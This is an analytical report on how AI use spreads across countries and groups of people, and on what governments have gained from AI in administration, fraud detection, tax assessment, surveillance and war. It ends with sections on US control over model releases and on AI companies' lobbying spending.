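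### From Windows computers to whole populations

Microsoft cannot observe most of these people directly. Misra and colleagues begin with Windows users who share diagnostic data and spend at least 90 minutes a month on their machines, and count how many visit any of 19 AI sites or apps. They multiply this share by a factor for how common computers are in the country, which gives the desktop share d. They then use r, the ratio of phone to computer traffic on the web, to add people who use AI on phones:

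AI user share = d + (d × r) − d × (d × r)

The last term removes people counted on both devices.

In a country where d is 4% and phones produce four times as much traffic as computers, the formula gives 4 + 16 − 0.6 = 19.4%. Phones account for almost four-fifths of that estimate, although Microsoft observed none of the phone use. In a country where d is 20% and phone and computer traffic are equal, the result is 36%, and phones account for less than half. The method assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split the rest of their browsing. Any error in this assumption matters most in poorer countries, where phones produce most of the traffic.

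In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to share their data, so Misra and colleagues mix the local result with the world average. For example, if 60% of a country's observed users visit AI sites, the world average is 30% and the country's sharing rate is half the average, they record 45%. This makes countries look more alike than they are. Microsoft's figures for early 2025 are 27% for Denmark and 26% for Italy, but in the European Union's 2025 household survey, 48% of people aged 16 to 74 in Denmark and 20% in Italy said they had recently used generative AI. The mixing may explain part of why the two sources differ.

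China is the largest weakness in the data. Misra and colleagues warn that their data for the country are partly incomplete, and their list of sites omits ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi, two of the most popular Chinese chatbots. They estimated that China had more than 195 million users in 2025, about 20% of its working-age population, after DeepSeek's launch more than doubled the rate. China counts as part of the South in this comparison, because the North has only a fifth of the world's population, too few people to include both China and the rich countries. Nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people live in China. If China's true rate were ten points higher than Microsoft's estimate, the South's rate would rise by about 2.3 points, and the latest gap between North and South would shrink from 12.6 points to about 10.3.

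Microsoft's world total also looks low. Its figure of 18.8% of roughly 5.3 billion working-age people is about a billion users of all AI products together, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone in September 2026. Part of the gap arises because some ChatGPT users are over 64, some have more than one account, and ChatGPT probably grew over the summer, but phone use that Microsoft misses is a likely cause too. ChatGPT's users have increasingly moved from its website to its app, so an estimate based on computer use may also understate growth.

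Misra and colleagues checked their results against Google searches for ChatGPT and found high interest in several developing countries, including Pakistan and Sri Lanka. This fits their estimate that a third of internet users in Pakistan use AI, but not their estimate of 12% for Sri Lanka, which is among the lower rates in their list. Their data are better evidence of the broad difference between rich and poor countries than of any one country's rank.

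### Where people use Claude

Anthropic publishes a similar index for its chatbot, Claude. The index divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means use per working-age person is average. India accounted for 5.8% of Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic. But India has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so its score is only about 0.3.

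Anthropic (2026) compared a million conversations from one week in February 2026 with earlier samples. The 20 countries with the highest use per person had 48% of all per-capita use, up from 45% in August 2025. Within the United States, use became more even, as the top five states' share of per-capita use fell from 30% to 24% over the same six months. But this convergence has slowed, and Anthropic now expects the states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from an earlier estimate of two to five.

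The 48% is the top 20 countries' share of the total when every country's use per person is added up, so Singapore counts as much as India. It is not their share of users or conversations. If 150 countries had equal use per person, any 20 of them would have 13%. The rise to 48% shows that the average small rich country has pulled further ahead of the average poor one, but not that a typical person in a poor country has fallen behind, because most people in poor countries live in a few very large ones.

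Claude's users are a small and unusual part of the market. More than a third of conversations on its website in February concerned computing and mathematics, and most of Claude's rapid growth in consumer use came after that sample. In contrast to the pattern in Anthropic's logs, OpenAI reported from its own logs that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Comparing proportional growth favours countries that start with few users, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a free, popular product spreads more evenly than a specialised one.

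### Does national income explain the difference?

Microsoft and Anthropic both find that people in richer countries use AI more. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's income per person and its AI use, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, as summarised in Chiang's *The Geography of AI*, use per person is 0.7% higher for every 1% increase in income, so a country twice as rich would use Claude 1.6 times as much per person (2^0.7). The relationship looks stronger among American states, at 1.8%, so a state twice as rich would use Claude 3.5 times as much per person.

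Income predicts AI use less well for US states than for countries. Chiang takes this as a sign that a place's industries and economic structure drive adoption more than its income does. Washington, DC, has the highest usage score in the country and uses Claude mainly to edit documents and look up information, while California specialises in programming and New York in finance. A state with many offices and software companies will tend to be rich and to have many uses for AI, so income may be correlated with adoption without causing it.

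Some recent changes are also hard to attribute to income. South Korea's adoption rate rose by 15 points in a year to 40.6%, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. Its income can't have grown nearly that fast, and Microsoft attributes much of the rise to models that became substantially better in Korean. The United States, one of the world's richest countries, ranked only 21st in the second quarter of 2026, at 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

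In a rough breakdown of Microsoft's figures for early 2026, differences in internet access explain more of the gap in AI use between North and South than differences in use among people already online.

| Share of population | North | South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| With digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| Using AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

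Dividing the last row by the first gives the rate of AI use among people with internet access, which is 31% in the North and 23% in the South. The North-South ratio falls from 1.79 to 1.30. On a logarithmic scale, internet access accounts for a little over half of the gap and digital skills for another tenth. The remaining third is a difference between people who have both access and skills, and could reflect price, language, type of work or errors in the phone estimates.

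Misra and colleagues argue that access is the main barrier to AI use in the least connected countries. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access, AI use averaged 9% of the working-age population, compared with 17% across the 111 countries with their own estimates. Among people with internet access, use was higher in those 15 countries (23%) than in the others (20%). However, where few people are online, those few are likely to be richer and better educated than everyone else. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who come online later may therefore take up AI more slowly.

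The same calculation can produce absurd results where data are sparse. It puts AI use in Burundi at 55% of internet users, higher than in Norway, because it divides an average for East Africa by Burundi's own very low rate of internet access. Misra and colleagues left such countries out of the group of 15.

### Age, education, occupation and sex

National averages cannot show who within a country uses AI. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in early 2024 and early 2025 whether they had ever used ChatGPT.

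| US adults | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 34% |
| Under 30 | 43% | 58% |
| 65 and over | 6% | 10% |
| Postgraduate degree | 37% | 52% |
| High school or less | 12% | 18% |

Gaps in use between groups of people changed much like the gaps between countries, growing in percentage points but shrinking as ratios. The gap between the most and least educated groups grew from 25 points to 34, while the ratio fell from 3.1 to 2.9. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults followed the same pattern. Every group gained users, but in early 2025 more than four in five Americans without education beyond high school had still never tried ChatGPT.

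Use at work also differs by education. In the 2024 Real-Time Population Survey, about 40% of workers with a university degree used generative AI in their jobs, twice the rate of workers without one. More than 40% of managers and computer specialists used it, compared with about one in five blue-collar workers. Generative AI spread unusually fast to reach a fifth of blue-collar workers within two years, but people in well-paid office jobs still have the most opportunities to gain from it.

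The largest study of ChatGPT's own logs is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They used software to sort about a million messages by topic, so no researcher had to read them. They inferred users' sex from first names. The share of active users with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the months after ChatGPT's release to 48% by June 2025. People aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

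Chatterji and colleagues also matched some users to public information about their education and jobs. Among users with a postgraduate education, 48% of messages were about work, compared with 37% among those without a bachelor's degree. The share was 57% for users in computing jobs and 40% for those in non-professional jobs. These gaps are much smaller than those in who uses ChatGPT at all, which suggests that workers without degrees who adopt it find plenty of uses for it. But the study covers only consumer accounts, and employers often buy business accounts for well-paid office staff, so the real difference in work use is probably larger.

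Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations around the end of 2023 and linked their answers to government records. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. Some of that gap may have closed since, as it has among ChatGPT's users overall, but equal numbers of male and female users do not guarantee equal use at work. The records also showed that workers who used ChatGPT had earned slightly more than their colleagues before it existed, so a simple comparison of users' and non-users' pay would have wrongly attributed that earlier difference to ChatGPT.

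### Trying AI and relying on it

Most of these figures only count users, but the Real-Time Population Survey also measures how much time people spend using AI. In August 2025, about 37% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, and that use took up 5.7% of all working hours. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average of 15% of a user's working time, or about six hours in a 40-hour week. The share of hours was up from 4.1% in November 2024, and the number of people using AI also grew over that period.

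Use outside work grew faster than use for work. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of consumer ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. On Claude's website, the share of personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026. The average value of a task, which Anthropic bases on what Americans in the matching occupation earn, fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour over the same period. Anthropic suggests that early adopters came for valuable specialised work such as programming, while later ones ask about sports results and home repairs. School holidays also affected the comparison by reducing the share of coursework.

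Wider access can therefore make average use look less sophisticated, even if no individual's use has changed. By contrast, Anthropic found that people in some poor countries use Claude for more complex work than people in rich countries, because technically skilled early adopters still make up most of the users there. Their conversations are weak evidence of how useful the next hundred million people would find it. Nam reports a related difference in Microsoft's data, where users in the South concentrate more on learning and skills, while those in the North more often use AI for shopping, searching and feedback.

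People also use models of different quality. The small minority of ChatGPT users who pay generally get stronger models and higher limits. On paid Claude accounts, which can use every type of Claude model, people chose Opus, the strongest at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. The share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude's website for each additional $10 in a task's hourly value, and by 2.8 points among developers who connect to Claude through its programming interface. People with the most valuable work therefore also tend to use the best models. The effect among website users is modest, since a task worth $60 an hour would be only six points more likely to go to Opus than one worth $20.

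### Do people get better at using AI?

If people learn by using AI, those who started early could keep an advantage even after everyone has access. Anthropic tested this by comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude classified the longer-term users' conversations as successful about five percentage points more often.

Experienced users also use Claude more for work, and their requests take more education to understand. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, experienced users' advantage fell to about three points. It rose to four when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. Choosing easier tasks therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

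The controls do not rule out selection among people. Early adopters may have been better at giving clear instructions from the start, and users who got poor results may have left. An invented example shows how much the second effect could matter. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed 80% of the time, the other half succeed 60% of the time, and nobody ever improves. Newcomers average 70%. If 16% of the stronger group and 64% of the weaker group leave within six months, the remaining users average

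(84 × 80% + 36 × 60%) / 120 = 74%

That produces the whole four-point advantage without any learning. Overall, 40% of users would have left, which is within the range of losses that Apptopia measured for the Claude app. But weaker users would have to leave four times as often as stronger ones, so a mixture of learning and selection is more plausible. Anthropic accepts that it cannot yet separate the two with its data.

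Following the same people over time would remove permanent differences between them, but users gain experience while the models improve, so either could raise a person's success rate. A better test would compare newcomers' progress over their first few months with that of long-standing users over the same months. Both groups would have the same models, so faster improvement among the newcomers would be evidence of learning, provided the analysis included people who later quit. Training randomly chosen users would show whether the skill can be taught.

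How long the advantage lasts depends partly on whether it is learned. If people can acquire the skill in six months, newcomers can catch up, and the gap will persist only while the tools keep changing enough to reward recent practice. If the advantage comes from education or technical ability that people had before AI, some will still get much better results even when everyone has equal access to chatbots. Anthropic says AI could widen differences in pay by helping skilled early adopters most. But the four-point advantage it found is in the success of conversations, and nobody has yet shown how much of that turns into income.

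## What governments have gained: inventories, trials and field results

AI could add to state capacity, meaning a government's ability to do what it decides to do, such as collect tax, deliver services, police or fight. Most published figures on government use of AI count purchases or users, which shows that a government bought a system or that staff opened it, but not that the state can now do something better. Showing that requires measuring a result, such as tax assessed or fraud stopped, and comparing it with what would have happened without AI.

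### Counting uses in the US government

American federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The lower figure of 1,757 matches the "more than 1,700" uses that Martorana, the government's chief information officer, announced in *AI in Action* in January 2025. Agencies probably added entries to the 2024 list after that.

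| Year | Entries | Agencies listing uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 720 | 21 |
| 2024 | about 2,130 | at least 37 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 |

Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started reporting research projects and had not greatly changed its use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the 2025 increase would be about 51% instead of 69%.

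Many entries describe plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted half of the 3,611 listed use cases (1,818). Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known status were in pilot or an earlier stage, and that agencies had already retired about 9%, so perhaps a third of the list was in regular operation. The list rarely shows whether a retired system failed, finished its job or was replaced by a better product.

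The list also counts every entry equally, whether it is a chatbot for 10,000 employees or a program that one laboratory uses to sort images. It shows fairly well where activity is concentrated, since 13 large agencies hold 76% of the entries, but it shows very little about how much work AI does.

The list omits the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, where AI might add most to government power. Brookings notes that it also omits systems introduced through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office the Trump administration set up in 2025. The uses that agencies do disclose often lack the most important details. Agencies marked 445 entries as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact entries lacked some of the required information about how the agency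 limits the risks.

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The IRS was still developing 61% of them. It gave no expected benefit for more than a quarter of the entries, and its internal list left out several tools that help build criminal cases. One research unit had meanwhile lost 63 employees who worked on AI, including some the IRS needed to finish its projects.

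There is much less information on how many officials use AI. FedScoop reports that, according to a senior White House budget official, in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot, but this doesn't show how many of them used it.

### Minutes saved with Copilot

British departments have published the most detailed trials of office AI. The three main trials all began in autumn 2024 and tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs.

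| Trial | Licences | Comparison with non-users | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve government organisations | 20,000 | None | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | Interviews and a few observed tasks | Small savings, no evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Survey of 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes saved a day |

The 26-minute figure comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Near the end of the trial, staff picked the range that best described their daily time saving, from under five minutes to over an hour, and the analysts averaged the midpoints. About 80% of licence holders counted as active users, which required only one interaction in 30 days. Only 7,115 people answered the survey. If everyone else saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be about nine minutes.

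The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used a stricter method. Staff kept a diary of each task for a week, recording how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The difference counted as a saving only if they used the result and would have done the task anyway. Otherwise the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose three tasks would each take 30 minutes by hand and take 10 with Copilot, but one result goes in the bin. The average saving is then

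(20 + 20 − 10) / 3 = 10 minutes

which is half of what a simple before-and-after comparison gives. On this method, written work still came out ahead, while scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot than without.

The department found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. The study could hardly have detected a gain, because only about a third of participants returned a diary, six non-users gave interviews, and nobody measured how much work the department completed. Press coverage nevertheless treated the finding as a negative result. Whether the time saved leads to better government remains unproven.

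The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) is the only one of the three with a large comparison group. After adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day, or about 4% of a 7.5-hour day. The estimate still relies on self-reports. Managers and colleagues had nominated many of the users, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and public-facing Jobcentre staff did not take part.

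Ministers quote much larger sums. In May 2026 the British government told Parliament that digital reform could bring gains of up to £45 billion a year, including up to £36 billion from simplifying and automating services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). These are estimates, and nobody has observed savings on that scale. In the same month the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that weak evidence was shaping large spending decisions and that most studies look only at time or cost, as Eichler reports in *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* (2026). A department that answers letters faster but less accurately would look like a success in such a study.

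### Benefits and fraud

Auditors' figures are more useful than ministers' because auditors have more reason to be sceptical. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25. The overpayment rate for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in a year, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). At the time, the department had one machine-learning model in operation and four more in development and testing.

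That model looks for suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. It was about three times as good at finding high-risk claims as manual sampling, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. Its estimated savings since May 2022 were £4.4 million. Over roughly the same period, a programme of staff reviews of existing claims saved £581 million. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* reports that about 6,000 people were working on those reviews by March 2025 and had checked 1.15 million claims.

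The reviewers thus saved 132 times as much as the model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which handles only advances and probably costs far less than 6,000 salaries. But the gap is too large for machine learning to be the main reason overpayments fell. All of the department's counter-fraud work since 2022 saved about £4.5 billion, according to Civil Service World's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP’s fraud strategy, NAO warns*, and the model accounts for 0.1 per cent of that.

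American claims are larger and harder to check. Kiplinger's *U.S. Treasury's AI is Catching Tax Cheats and Saving Billions* says the Treasury prevented or recovered $4 billion in improper payments, mainly through machine learning. The Treasury's own breakdown for the 2024 financial year attributed $1 billion to faster detection of cheque fraud with machine learning, and most of the rest to better screening of risky payments. Improper payments by federal agencies nevertheless rose to an estimated $186 billion in 2025, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal agencies’ estimated improper payments rose to $186bn in 2025*.

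Better data can matter more than a better algorithm. The Treasury's Do Not Pay service checks whether people due to receive federal money are eligible. It saved $109 million in a year after gaining temporary access to the Social Security Administration's full death records, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI-Based Tools Help Treasury Fight Fraud, GAO Report Says*. The service uses machine learning to match names, but the death records were the new addition. A government that already keeps good records can therefore gain more from AI than one without them, which would widen the gap between strong and weak states.

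Some systems were halted or abandoned. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, which combined personal data from many government agencies to flag possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. During testing, the designers corrected a bias against foreigners, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch citizens. It also found no more real problems than caseworkers did, and the city abandoned it.

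Britain still uses its model for advances, although the department's own analysis, published in July 2025, found that it flagged some groups disproportionately, including older claimants. Outsiders can't easily tell how many similar systems exist. British public bodies are supposed to publish a record of each algorithm they use in decisions, but only 125 records existed in early 2026, and 11 of them mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*.

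### Two experiments in Senegal

Two experiments involving Senegal's national tax administration provide the best evidence that an algorithm can make a state more capable, and some of the best evidence that it can fail.

In the first trial, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (*Discretion versus algorithms*, 2026) studied a property census in the capital, Dakar. Owners owe tax on the rent a property could earn, but few sales or rents are on record, so officials had always judged values on the spot. The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods with more than 41,600 properties into two groups. Officials kept using their judgement in one group, while in the other an algorithm predicted each value from satellite images and the features that officials recorded. The researchers also calculated the values a second algorithm would have predicted from remotely collected data alone. They compared all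 the results with professional valuations of 2,289 properties.

| Method | Reduction in average error | Effective tax rate on the most valuable fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgement | – | 1.7% |
| Algorithm with officials' data | 45% | 5.2% |
| Algorithm with remote data only | 56% | 6.6% |

The law implied a rate of 8.6% for the most valuable fifth of properties. Under the officials' judgement, owners of the cheapest properties faced a higher rate (3.8%) than owners of the most expensive ones. The officials did not know what expensive houses were worth. They also undervalued them when shown photographs in a test where they had nothing to gain, so corruption does not seem to have been the cause. The algorithm did better without the officials' input because some of the features they typed in were wrong.

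The remote-data algorithm raised the total tax assessed by 68%, and the tax paid per franc spent on valuation rose from 8.5 francs to 35. Revenue also depends on a different agency, which delivers the bills and collects the money, and before the census only about 9% of owners in these neighbourhoods paid the tax. Officials were still better than the algorithm at not overvaluing the cheapest properties, so Knebelmann and colleagues suggest keeping human judgement for the bottom fifth if the government wants to protect poor owners.

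In the second experiment, inspectors chose half of the businesses in the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring formula selected the other half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, found that audits selected by the formula uncovered 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the formula's audits than their own. World Bank staff later reproduced the results by re-running the calculations, according to Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*.

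The difference between the two tasks probably explains the opposite results. The property algorithm learned from 4,916 professional valuations, so it had correct answers to imitate. Nobody has a list of how much each business evaded, so the audit formula relied on general warning signs, while experienced inspectors knew things about local firms that were not in the data. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

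Richer data may change that. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used Italian tax returns and past audits in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* to simulate replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones that an algorithm chose. Detected evasion rose by as much as 38% in the simulation. But the simulation assumes that inspectors would carry out the audits the algorithm chose, and in Senegal inspectors' unwillingness to follow the formula affected the outcome.

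### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments can also use AI to control people. The leading study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition in response to protest and whether it works. It combines 9,267 reported incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to TerraDaily. Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition, and more high-resolution cameras to accompany it, in the three months after unrest in their area.

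It is harder to show that the cameras then reduced protest. Places that expect trouble buy more cameras, so a simple comparison could make cameras look as if they caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not whether they have a grievance. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = a + b × W + c × (W × past AI purchases) + other factors

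where W measures how well the weather suits a protest. A positive b means that such weather brings people out, and a negative c means that it does so less in places that have already bought a lot of facial recognition. If suitable weather raised the chance of a protest by ten percentage points in an ordinary city and by six in a heavily equipped one, for example, c would capture the missing four.

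They found the negative c they were looking for, and it remained after they controlled for differences in local wealth. They acknowledged that they could not estimate the technology's effect on unrest directly, so the study does not estimate how many protests the technology prevented. Cities that bought cameras may also have hired more police or watched social media more closely. The record of unrest comes from news reports, and authorities that monitor their streets better may also be better at censoring those reports.

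The clearest effect size is for companies that won facial-recognition contracts, which produced about 49% more software in the following two years than before. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI helps the government stay in control and that the government's demand helps the AI industry advance.

The same economists later found, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years of domestic unrest. Russian police have used Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-payment system, to identify people who had joined earlier protests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. These findings show that governments buy and use such systems, but how much protest the systems prevent outside China is unknown. Even China's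 dense camera network did not stop demonstrations against pandemic restrictions in several large cities in November 2022, after the study's data end.

Democracies publish somewhat more about police AI, but hardly anything about results. The US Department of Justice listed 315 AI uses for 2025, 188 of them active, and withheld others, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Law enforcement made up 62% of the deployed uses. Harm is easier to document than benefit, because a wrongly arrested person can sue. By March 2026, false facial-recognition matches had led to at least nine known wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Nobody publishes the number of searches or correct identifications, so the error rate is unknown. Biometric Update's *Digital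 authoritarianism increasing as AI-enhanced surveillance reshapes federal policies under Trump* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has failed to give accurate information about its purchases and contractors.

### Gains in war

Armed forces have adopted AI widely, but most of what the public knows comes from officials, soldiers or companies with something to promote. The few figures available are about speed and staffing.

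The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data to help soldiers find and choose targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of the more than 2,000 targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, this compares exercises with a real war, and the reduction also reflects two decades of progress in sensors and networks. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Brookings, later reported that the Defense Department used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro, but Claude's contribution is not public.

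In Ukraine, small drones often fail because jamming cuts the pilot's signal just before they reach the target. Software that recognises the target and steers the final approach avoids this problem. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that such software raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from between five and ten to fewer than two, which is a large gain for a country short of soldiers and equipment if the estimate holds across the front. However, the figure is an estimate from the field, and the opponent can copy the software or change its defences.

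Israel's former military chief Aviv Kochavi said that the country's intelligence officers once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system produced 100 a day. Those figures don't show whether the targets were well chosen. In 2024 +972 Magazine, citing intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. It also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person and that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean that up to about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Tech Policy Press reports that researchers say such heavy reliance on automated recommendations erodes accountability because it leaves people few ways to contest a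 decision.

The public evidence on China is almost entirely about purchases. Researchers at Georgetown University found more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The contracts covered uses ranging from drones to intelligence analysis and involved many suppliers outside the traditional arms industry. China has not fought a major war in this period, so even its own commanders may not know how well the systems work.

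Secrecy can bias this record in either direction. Governments hide successes that an enemy could study and failures that would embarrass them. They tend to publicise gains that help deter rivals or justify budgets.

### Power over model releases

A state can also gain power over AI by controlling the companies that make it. On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed an order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that, under the order's terms, the framework is voluntary and creates no mandatory licence.

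Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. A company that cannot check every customer's nationality has little choice but to withdraw the product from everyone, as Anthropic did. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the action.

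OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was next. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model but did so at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer the model only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. It objected to making such a process the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

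Whether this amounts to licensing depends on whether one looks at the law or at how companies behave. A licensing scheme requires companies to get permission before they act and penalises those that go ahead without it. The June order does neither, and Just Security argues that it lawfully could not, because Congress has not authorised such a scheme and the courts would quickly block one. But the export-control action used a separate, existing power, so after 12 June a developer that refused a "voluntary" request knew the government could use that power against its product.

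The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both argue that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The second adds that the administration reportedly completed the details of its framework in August but did not publish them. OpenAI's decision to restrict a major product without a formal order is the best evidence for their view. Still, three models in one month are a small sample, and an ordinary licensing system would include published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

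The lack of rules may give officials more power, since a company cannot know in advance what will satisfy them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might begin with safety and end with control over what models may say. A government can also acquire the power to stop a model more easily than the ability to judge one. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the previous administration, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and called the result "opaque, almost vibes-based".

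This power does not extend to open-weight models that people have already downloaded, including Chinese ones only months behind the frontier. RANE warns that holding back American releases could help Chinese developers win customers abroad. The power also belongs mainly to the US government, because most frontier developers are American. A ban on foreign users could cut off other governments.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

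The US government, which withdrew Anthropic's models, relies on private companies for much of its AI. Brookings found that contractors built or helped to build about 63% of the more than 1,600 projects in the 2025 US inventory whose entries give details of development. Among systems in full use, the figure was 72%. For projects not yet in use, in-house teams and contractors had roughly equal shares. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, so that more of the newer projects are in-house, or that they may be able to make prototypes but need a company to get them working at scale.

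Staffing evidence favours the second explanation. In about 15 months from the start of 2025, the federal government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, and it dismissed or lost some of the specialists it had hired the year before. An agency without its own experts finds it hard to check a supplier's claims or switch suppliers.

The general-purpose tools come from very few companies. The White House official named ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini as examples of chatbots, and all three British trials tested the same product, Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft already supplied the software for the documents, email and meetings that Copilot works on, so a department that wanted a rival assistant would have to connect it to that software or replace the software too.

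Suppliers can also refuse to sell to governments, as Anthropic did when it declined an agreement with the US Department of War. The department could sign with OpenAI instead because several developers were near the frontier and wanted the contract. If there had been only one supplier, the department would have had to go without the technology or compel the supplier to provide it.

The US government is in a stronger position than its purchases suggest, because it can block a release, switch between several domestic developers and, as the export-control action showed, impose large costs on a company within days. It cannot easily build a frontier model itself, because private companies own the chips and employ the researchers. Smaller countries usually depend on these companies too, but without the same control over them. A British department that builds its work around an American model depends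 on the company's prices and product decisions and, since June 2026, on whether Washington lets the company serve foreigners.

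## Political influence: lobbying and campaign records

AI companies spent more on trying to influence the US government as it gained ways to control them. American companies must report their federal lobbying expenses every quarter, and campaign committees must name their donors. These records show how much money went into politics, but judging what it achieved requires comparing what the companies asked for with what passed.

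### Spending on lobbying

| Company | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $20 million | $26.3 million | $5.9 million (third quarter) |
| Amazon | about $19 million | $17.9 million | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $9 million | $13.1 million | about $6.5 million (first half) |
| Microsoft | about $9 million | $9.4 million | about $5 million (first half) |
| Nvidia | under $1 million | $4.9 million | $1.25 million (second quarter) |
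| Anthropic | did not exist | $3.1 million | $3.5 million (first half) |
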